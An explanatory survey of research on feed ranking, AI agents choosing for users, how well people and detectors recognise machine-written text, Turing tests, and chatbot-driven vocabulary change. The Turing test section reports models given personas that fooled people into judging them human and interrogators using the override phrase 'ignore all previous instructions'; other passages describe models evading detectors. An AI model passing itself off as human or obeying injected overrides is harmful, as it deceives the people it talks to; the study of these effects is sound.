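Longer use doesn't necessarily mean that people are more satisfied, since a person can spend ten minutes arguing under a post they wish they had never seen. To test this, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

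Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility to the other side, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. So engagement seems to be a passable guide to what people want in general, but a poor one for politics.

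Ranking by stated preference also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. But with only about 20 tweets per person, there may have been few civil tweets by opponents to promote.

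In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults compared a feed that maximised engagement with feeds they had curated themselves, and were generally more satisfied with their own. Some of that satisfaction may have come from having made the feeds themselves. Companies also have some reason to resist such changes, because they could reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they demoted hostile posts. People liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the comparison group, but the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

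### Who uses the controls

A user who dislikes the ranking can often switch to a feed of followed accounts, mark posts as unwanted, or reset their recommendations. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 24% were using X's chronological feed, which is one of the better figures for how many people use such a feed. The ranked feed is X's default, so most of these people must have chosen the chronological one, but the figure covers only active US users in 2023.

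YouGov found that 57% of older US adults preferred a chronological feed and 16% an algorithmic one. Among adults under 30, 51% preferred an algorithmic feed and 30% a chronological one. Many older users may therefore be using algorithmic feeds when they would prefer chronological ones.

Other figures depend heavily on the question asked. In Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), 50% of UK respondents said they had acted to change their algorithm after seeing something harmful or unwanted. In a consultancy's survey, reported in Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*, 94% of regular users said they had taken action to manage what they see, but someone who muted a single account years ago could truthfully say yes. Neither figure shows whether people kept using the controls. The experiment on X doesn't show this either, because participants were paid to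 stay on their assigned feed.

Some people don't know what a feed's controls do. *The Ranking Effect* cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence recommendations. But explaining the system may not be enough. In *When knowing more means doing less*, a 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, those who knew more about feed algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less inclined to correct or report it. The paper suggests they had become cynical about their power to change anything, though the survey didn't measure cynicism.

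Companies have been working on controls that let people say more directly what they want to see. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users shape deliberately, cites reports that Instagram would test new controls and that Threads was developing a way for users to "tag" its algorithm. For now, anyone who leaves a ranked feed because they dislike its politics may also want to review the accounts they follow, since the experiment on X suggests that those accounts still reflect some of the ranking's influence.

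### Agents that choose and then act

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse also choose on a person's behalf, but their choices can lead to a purchase or a sent email. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under $150 a night. The agent compares 40 hotels and presents one for payment. The person approves it because the price, dates and address on the confirmation screen are correct, and never learns that one of the other 39 hotels was cheaper and nearer the station.

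When an agent asks a person to confirm a purchase, they can catch a wrong date or price, but this does little to protect them from a poor selection. They could ask the agent for its three best options and why it rejected the cheapest hotel, or spend five minutes on a booking site. That is probably worth the effort for a week's stay costing $1,000, but not for a $9 phone charger, which they may as well let the agent choose.

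## Tests of whether people can recognise machine-made content

An agent that books a hotel may also email the owner about parking, and the owner may wonder whether a guest or a machine wrote the message. To find out how well people can tell, researchers mix machine-made items with human ones and ask people to sort them. Suppose a reader sorts 100 texts, half of them machine-made:

| | Reader says "machine" | Reader says "human" |
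|---|---|---|
| 50 machine-made texts | 40 | 10 |
| 50 human texts | 5 | 45 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine-made texts that the reader calls machine-made, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the reader calls machine-made, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. Both rates are needed to judge how well a reader can tell the texts apart, because someone who called every text machine-made would score 100% on both. Someone who tossed a coin would score about 50% on both.

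### Readers who use AI to write

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, an AI model wrote a counterpart of similar length with the same title and subtitle. The readers labelled each article as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision. They never learned which articles they had mislabelled.

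All nine people read the first 60 articles, for which GPT-4o had written the machine-made half:

| Readers | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used AI for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 |
| Five who often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 |

One of the first people the researchers tested, who edited AI-written text every day, scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who also did well. The four people with little such experience did hardly better than chance, but were nearly as confident as these five experts. Luck is unlikely to explain the experts' results, but there were only five of them, and they may have been unusually attentive readers before they ever used AI.

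The five experts went on to read four more sets of 60 articles, making 300 in all. The table shows how many of the machine-made articles they caught:

| Source of the machine-made articles | Average of the five experts | Annotator 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
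| o1-pro, instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI | 74% | 0% | 100% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a machine-made one that it took for human.

The inexperienced readers looked for the wrong things. They treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than AI does, when the opposite is true. The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, including the models' habit of listing exactly three things. They also noticed when everyone quoted in an article spoke the same way.

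Different experts noticed different signs, which helps explain why their combined vote did better than any one of them. Only one noticed the names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

Annotator 3 failed on o1-pro because that model used contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human writer. The reader mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third sets, but in two-thirds of those for o1-pro. Annotator 2, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of its articles but also mistook 30% of the human-written articles in that set for machine-made ones. The ability to detect machine-made text seems to depend partly on knowing the particular model.

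### How often an accusation is right

Half of the articles in this test were machine-made. If only one text in ten were, readers with the same skill would wrongly flag many more human texts for each machine-made text they caught. Among 1,000 texts, 100 would be machine-made and 900 human. An expert with the rates from the first set would catch about 93 of the 100 and wrongly flag 36 of the 900, so 72% of the flagged texts would be machine-made. (This uses the 4.0% false positive rate in the paper's table. The 3.3% rate in its text would raise the share to 76%.) An inexperienced reader would catch 57 and wrongly flag 465, so only 11% of the flagged texts would be machine-made.

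| Share of texts that are machine-made | Expert's accusations that are right | Inexperienced reader's accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 10% | 72% | 11% |
| 50% | 96% | 52% |

When 10% of texts are machine-made, an inexperienced reader's suspicion raises the chance that a particular text is machine-made only to 11%, so it is almost no use as evidence. An expert's judgement is more useful for clearing people of using AI than for accusing them of it, because at the same base rate more than 99% of the texts an expert calls human were written by people.

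The majority vote labelled none of the 150 human articles as machine-made, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, if one text in ten were machine-made, about 85% of the texts it flagged would be machine-made. A teacher would need better evidence than that to punish a student for using AI, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay.

### Whether experts can still tell

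All of these articles came from models released in 2024. No test of experts on 2026 models seems to be as thorough, and the closest has only one reader. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a student researcher judged whether people or Claude had written each of 120 introductions to scientific papers. The student identified 108 correctly, but mistook six of Claude's for human writing and six human ones for Claude's. This suggests that some people can still do well, but one reader's results can't show how common that is.

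Most people are still bad at recognising machine-written text. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. The people were correct about 59% of the time, compared with about 88% for two automatic detectors.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell an AI's advice from an expert's. A lecturer in economics knows what a good economics essay contains, but a current model can produce an essay with the same content. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study instead knew the models' habits of style.

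Experts have therefore probably kept some of their advantage, but they need regular exposure to new models to maintain it. The advantage could also shrink as people adopt AI wording themselves. When the experts in Russell and colleagues' study mistook human writing for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve".

### What machines can now recognise

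In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked as naive. The author was cleared of misconduct. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, recount the episode and argue that the magazine was only a few months ahead of its time.

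Researchers gave current models one text at a time, with no web access or samples of anyone's writing, and asked who had written it. Across 36,427 essays, news articles, stories, peer reviews and other documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. At Gemini's rates, 99% of flagged texts would be machine-made even if only one text in 100 were.

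Gemini's false positive rate may be higher on recent writing. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram classified as human-written. If all of these were mistakes, and one text in 100 were machine-made, only about two-thirds of the texts Gemini flagged would be machine-made. But some of the flagged articles may have been machine-made, and nobody can check.

The models could also identify which company's AI had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other companies. The models often cited tiny clues, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

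The models could also often name the person who wrote a human text. Desai and colleagues had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, but Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. That figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for those who hadn't posted there.

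A model might identify a paper's author just by knowing who works on the topic, so the researchers tested this on 34 new papers on language technology. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords and guessed two people who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time, and when it read the whole text and guessed the author, it was right 76% of the time. The full text gives more clues about both content and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate style, but it does show that the topic alone isn't enough to reach that accuracy.

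Desai and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks. An editor may recognise a regular contributor's prose, but it is hard to imagine anyone recognising the prose of thousands of strangers. Having an AI paraphrase a comment only partly protects its writer, cutting Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%.

### Texts that detectors miss

Detectors do much worse when a language model has a style to copy. *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, published by The Decoder, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages a model wrote after receiving five samples of an author's writing.

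| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0.7% at most | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% at most | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.7% at most | 18% | 29% |

Machine-written mathematics is even harder to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026) used an earlier version of Pangram than Desai and colleagues did. That version flagged at most a quarter of maths-heavy passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A proof probably leaves less room for a recognisable style than an essay does.

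Accuracy also depends on the detector. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99% of the time, while Qwen2-72B, an older model, was right 48.5% of the time. Someone who asks an outdated chatbot whether AI wrote an essay may therefore do no better than guessing.

Outside a test, there is usually no way to confirm whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero labelled 118 of them differently, including 108 that Pangram had labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. At least one detector was wrong about each of the 118 articles, but the comparison can't show which.

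### Telling a person from a machine in conversation

A reader of an article can only look for signs that a machine wrote it, but someone in a conversation can also ask questions. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 284 students and online workers for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator had five minutes and saw both conversations side by side. They later repeated the test with 205 other people and a 15-minute limit.

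Some of the models had instructions to play a persona, a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, where guessing would give 50%:

| Machine | Five minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with the persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% | 56% |
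| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | Not tested |

People who can't tell a human from an AI should be right half of the time. Those who talked to GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona were right only 27% of the time, so they must have been relying on misleading cues. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's idea of a human better than the real humans did. Some people even judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

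Most interrogators asked questions that a language model can answer easily. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

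Most of the reasons people gave for their choices had to do with style or the flow of the conversation, but people were more often right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something that any AI should know. A machine can feign ignorance too, so this sign may not stay reliable.

People who used chatbots often were no better at the test. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but using a chatbot often differs from editing its prose for a living, and a few short messages in slang contain little of the formal writing that made the articles recognisable as machine-made. The persona relied on the same informality that misled Annotator 3.

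More time might help people tell a machine from a human. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. The test used GPT-4, an older model, so participants' success may be due to the model or its instructions rather than the extra time. Tripling the time in Jones and Bergen's test did not lift people above chance.

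Software can do better than people on the same conversations. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave various programs 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute tests and asked which witness was human. GPTZero was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%, compared with 55% for the human interrogators. The persona misled Claude almost as badly as it misled people, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording. When the machine was ELIZA, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Claude was right every time. The machines in these transcripts are now old, and the detectors may have learned from their output, so the figures could be lower for current models.

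*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a test in which people talked to one witness at a time. This is closer to everyday life than a test in which people know that exactly one of two witnesses is a machine. Participants judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time.

### Voices and images

Talking aloud has given machines away more often than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken conversations in English and Chinese:

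| Speaker | Judged human in English | Judged human in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| The best machine in that language | 38% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |

In English, listeners correctly identified 62% of the best system's responses as artificial and mistook real speakers for machines 13% of the time. Readers usually do far worse with text. But newer models have since replaced some of those tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The listeners also knew that some voices might be artificial, a warning that people don't get when they answer a call from what sounds like a frightened relative.

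For visual art, *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Ragot and colleagues in which people were modestly able to recognise AI-made work. It also cites work by Köbis and Mossink in which detection depended on whether the researchers had selected the AI's outputs or taken them at random. Selection matters in any medium, because a person who makes 20 pictures with AI and posts the best one has already discarded those with obvious faults. Tests that use random outputs may therefore overstate how well people detect AI content in a feed.

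### Labels and provenance records

Labels could tell people whether AI helped make a work, but they also change how people judge it. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people found creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed AI had helped write it, even when the text was identical. Without labels, people can prefer AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers correctly identified the origin of poems only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

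Some of the lower rating may be reasonable, since a reader may value a poem about grief partly because the person who wrote it grieved. For a bus timetable or a drug leaflet, the same reaction would be underreliance. Writers also have a reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it lowers their ratings.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, recommend provenance records over asking users to detect machine-made content themselves. Under C2PA, a technical standard for such records, a camera or an image generator can attach a signed history to a file when creating it. Software can later check the signature and show where the file came from and what edits the history lists.

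These systems cover only the files that carry a label or record, and people may trust the rest too much. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures on a website are machine-made and 240 of those have a label. Of the 760 pictures without a label, 60 are machine-made. That is about 8%, compared with 30% of all the pictures, so a missing label is evidence that a picture is not machine-made. But people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove a label, so the 60 probably include many of the pictures that could do harm. Someone who has learned that unlabelled pictures are usually real may be least careful with an unlabelled fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe. A missing C2PA record is weaker evidence than a missing label, because many genuine photographs have no record and a screenshot of a picture can lose it.

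### What the author's identity leaves open

Many texts are partly the work of a person and partly the work of AI. Desai and colleagues asked separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. If a person wrote a text and AI then polished it, they counted the prose as AI-written, even when the AI had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram treats such a text as human-written until the editing passes a threshold. Two detectors can therefore classify the same text differently without either making an error, and one may flag a student who used AI to fix commas while the other does not.

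A text's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, so participants in a test should judge the two separately. In most detection tests they make only one judgement, such as whether an item is real or fake, which makes an accurate machine-written summary hard to classify. Loth and colleagues instead had 1,054 people rate news items on two scales, one for whether a machine or a person wrote the item and one for whether it was fake or legitimate. About 98% of the items were machine-made, so the study is weak evidence about how well people detect machine-made text, but later tests should use the same two scales.

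Whether a person or a machine wrote something matters when the claim is about the author, as in a post saying that a stretch cured the writer's back pain. A lonely person may also reasonably care whether anyone is behind the messages they receive. Most other claims are better checked directly. For example, a customer might get a text message, apparently from their bank, asking them to move their savings to a safe account. Even if they correctly decide that a person wrote it, they don't know whether that person works for the bank. They can find out by calling the number on their card.

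## People who write and talk like machines

The expert readers in Russell and colleagues' test sometimes mistook a human-written article for an AI-generated one because it contained a word such as "delve". That mistake will become more common if people pick up their vocabulary from chatbots. Written text is poor evidence of whether they do, since an essay may contain "delve" only because the writer pasted in a chatbot's sentence. Researchers have therefore studied unscripted speech.

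### "Delve" in unscripted podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed English-language podcasts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of the paper covers 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) published between 2017 and April 2026. To find the words ChatGPT favours, the researchers asked OpenAI's models to polish scientific abstracts written by people, and looked for words that became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top, along with words such as "showcase" and "intricacies".

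Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though in education it could have been due to chance. There was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight became less common. The change was statistically clear for 13 of the 28 and two of the eight.

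### A baseline made of other words

To judge whether people said "delve" more than expected, Yakura and colleagues estimated how often they would have said it if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a method called synthetic control. They chose other words whose use had risen and fallen like that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT, and weighted them so that their combined use matched that of "delve" as closely as possible. The combined use of those words after ChatGPT's release then served as the estimate.

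As an invented example, suppose "delve" and the mixture each appeared in 2.0% of episodes before ChatGPT, and afterwards "delve" appeared in 3.2% and the mixture in 2.2%. A simple before-and-after comparison would put ChatGPT's effect at 60%. But the mixture suggests that "delve" would have reached 2.2% without ChatGPT, so the estimated effect is 45%.

The method works only if ChatGPT didn't change how often people use the comparison words. If people started saying "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer and the rise in "delve" would look bigger than it was. The researchers therefore excluded from the comparison the 20 words closest in meaning, as well as words that ChatGPT overuses or underuses. They also treated each of 100 comparison words as if it were the one ChatGPT overuses, and none rose above its own baseline as much as "delve" did. Finally, they repeated the analysis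 of the words ChatGPT most overuses with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, and found no such change at any of them.

Scripted episodes could still undermine the result, because a host may be reading out something that ChatGPT wrote. The researchers kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers, and trained software to judge from the audio whether people were talking spontaneously. It was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes must have slipped through. If they made up a tenth of the sample and had originally contained "delve" as often as the rest, they would have had to contain it 5.4 times as often as before to produce the 44% rise by themselves. That is a large increase but a possible one, since the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold when GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, edited abstracts.

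Some other event could also have made these words popular at about the same time, but it would have had to boost the same words as ChatGPT. The method also does not show how the words reached the speakers. Some may have picked up "delve" from colleagues or articles without ever using a chatbot.

### Words carried over from a chatbot

In an experiment that didn't rely on podcasts, the same team had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot. They read the chatbot's description of a picture, picked the picture out from six, and then described it aloud themselves. The chatbot always said "mug" to some people and "cup" to others, chosen at random, and did the same with other pairs of synonyms. After 12 rounds of the game, followed by three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%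 of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

Random assignment makes it clear that the chatbot caused the difference. The whole experiment took place in one session, so how long the difference lasts is unknown. People also thought they were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them a reason to keep using the game's words. But when asked which word they preferred for a picture, they still chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. People copy words from human partners to a similar degree, so chatbots may be influencing speech in an ordinary way, though a few chatbots talk to far more people than any human does.

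### A smaller and more cautious study

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, August 2025) compared word use in 2019–2021 and 2023–2025 across 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Words associated with AI became about 23% more frequent on average, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change overall. Of the 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more frequent, five of them significantly, and six became less frequent, two of them significantly.

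"Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' figure, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The rates imply only about 31 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. The two studies' results for "delve" are therefore more similar than their significance tests suggest.

Anderson and colleagues do not settle what caused the change. They had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and many of the words were already becoming more common before its release. "Align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. The researchers also acknowledge that scripted advertisements and prepared questions remain in the transcripts. They took equal numbers of episodes from each period, but not equal numbers of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the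 later one, so some of the change may reflect who was talking.

ChatGPT probably caused at least part of the rise, since Yakura and colleagues used a larger sample and a stronger baseline and also ran an experiment. Both studies mainly concern people who talk publicly about technology in English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become more common in news writing while comparison words had not, but journalists may have used AI to write the articles.

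### The retreat from "delve"

In Yakura and colleagues' sample of podcasts on all subjects, the rise in "delve" didn't last, and by the last six months its use had fallen to about 35% below the expected level. The increases in "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" did last. In scientific abstracts, "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in spring 2024, around the time researchers named them as signs of AI, according to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025).

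Writers may have started avoiding these words, or newer models may have stopped producing them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favours the explanation that the models changed. Eleven of 17 marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those had fallen below their old level by 2026. Writers hiding their use of AI would presumably have dropped all the well-known markers, but some stayed common.

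Avoidance better explains the decline of "delve" in speech. If people had merely stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal, not fallen well below. GPT-5 uses the word less than people do, so speakers could instead be imitating GPT-5. But words that earlier models avoided didn't become rarer in speech, which suggests that people don't readily drop a word because chatbots avoid it. Hanson's prediction that people would try not to sound like machines seems to have come true for at least one word.

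### How much one word reveals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the word "delve" suggests that a text is machine-made. It is how many times more often the word appears in machine texts than in human ones. A reader who spots the word can multiply the starting odds that the text is machine-made by this ratio to get the new odds. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a word appears in 20% of machine texts and 1% of human ones. If a text was equally likely to be either, finding the word in it makes the odds 20 to 1 that a machine wrote it, or a chance of about 95%. If people pick up the word and use it in 5% of their texts, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%.

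| Machine texts with the word | Human texts with the word | Chance of machine authorship, if half of texts are machine-made | If one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 69% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 31% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, newer models have dropped the word, so it is no longer evidence. This change may matter more than people imitating models, since a 44% rise in human use would only raise that use from 1% to 1.44% and lower the 95% to 93%.

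A second suspicious word adds less evidence than it would alone, because someone who has picked up "delve" from a chatbot has probably picked up "intricate" as well. Two words that each have a ratio of 4 would have a combined ratio of 16 only if they were independent.

### Students and authors under suspicion

In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student, Orion Newby, a zero and reported him for using AI. A detector made by the company Turnitin had given his essay an AI score of 100%. Newby, who is autistic, denied using AI and had worked with a university tutor. His parents tried two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

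In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The university had ignored the other detectors' results and hadn't let him consult an adviser of his choice, and the official who issued the decision also handled the appeal. The professor had written an email that undermined the accusation. Marber concluded that the university had no sound basis for its finding but didn't say who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he hadn't used AI. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student accused of handing in AI-generated work also had an F overturned on appeal.

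Nobody knows how many accusations are false. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University's internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI without leaving enough evidence, and some innocent students may have been punished. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her while her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. The university has since stopped using Turnitin's AI detector.

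Essays from before ChatGPT give a cleaner measure, since any accusation that AI wrote them would be false. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the detectors GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged such essays, but that applicants who had submitted several were more likely to have at least one flagged. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one essay in 500, it would flag about 1% of people who submitted five, or 500 people out of 50,000.

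Publishers face similar disputes. Schmidt, Michel and Brammer report in *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use* that Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his crime novel, which had reportedly sold for $2 million, because they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had evolved. Falade denies using AI and has posted messages from 2021 about the book. Hachette cancelled the US release of Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*. Ballard says that an acquaintance who edited the book used AI. The public evidence doesn't settle either case.

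### Whether non-native writers are accused more often

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven AI detectors together misclassified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, while making almost no mistakes on American eighth-graders' essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the misclassified essays used more predictable wording. Asking ChatGPT to improve the essays' vocabulary made the detectors less likely to flag them, so using AI could have helped students avoid a false accusation.

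That result no longer describes all detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the sample was small, and cites later work in which carefully developed detectors weren't necessarily biased against non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin reported a significant difference only for texts under 300 words, and that evidence of bias against autistic writers, such as Newby, was still anecdotal. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some gave lower AI scores after editing and others gave higher ones, so a writer's risk depends a good deal on which detector the university uses.

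People may also be biased in whom they suspect of using AI. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed Americans press releases attributed to freelance writers with invented names and photographs. People had written all the releases, but the researchers had made half of them wordier to arouse suspicion. Participants suspected AI in 42.0% of cases when the writer appeared to be East Asian and 35.1% when the writer appeared to be a white American. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. In a separate experiment, participants suspected men more than women (42.2% and 35.3%).

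None of this measures how often teachers accuse non-native writers. The risk is plausible, especially with short texts and poor detectors, but its size today is unknown.

### What suspicion does to a reader's opinion

In Kadoma and colleagues' experiments, people who were sure that a person had written the text rated their likelihood of hiring the writer at about 75 out of 100, while those who were sure AI had written it gave about 40. Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, but people may also have suspected AI because they thought the writing was bad.

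Experiments that put different labels on the same work can separate the two. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites one in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when told that AI had made them. It also cites 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect when 254 people read very short stories labelled as human, AI or neither. With so few readers per label, the study could have missed a small effect. The penalty seems real in many settings, but suspicion probably doesn't explain all of a 35-point drop in willingness to hire.

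### Three students with the same sentence

Suppose three students each hand in an economics essay containing the sentence "Rent ceilings create an intricate interplay of incentives that leads to shortages." Ana has used chatbots for months and now writes like that herself. Ben pasted the sentence from a chatbot. Carl remembers the phrases from a lecture and doesn't know what they mean. A detector, or a teacher who dislikes "intricate", might treat all three alike.

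| | Drafts | Asked when a ceiling would not cause a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picked up a word | Show the essay growing | Says when it is above the market rent |
| Ben passed on AI text | Are missing, or gain whole paragraphs at once | May or may not know |
| Carl repeated phrases | Show the essay growing | Doesn't know |

Drafts are evidence of who wrote the text, and the question, like those Hanson set his students, tests understanding. Carl has learned little even though he wrote every word, and Ben may understand rent ceilings well but have been short of time.

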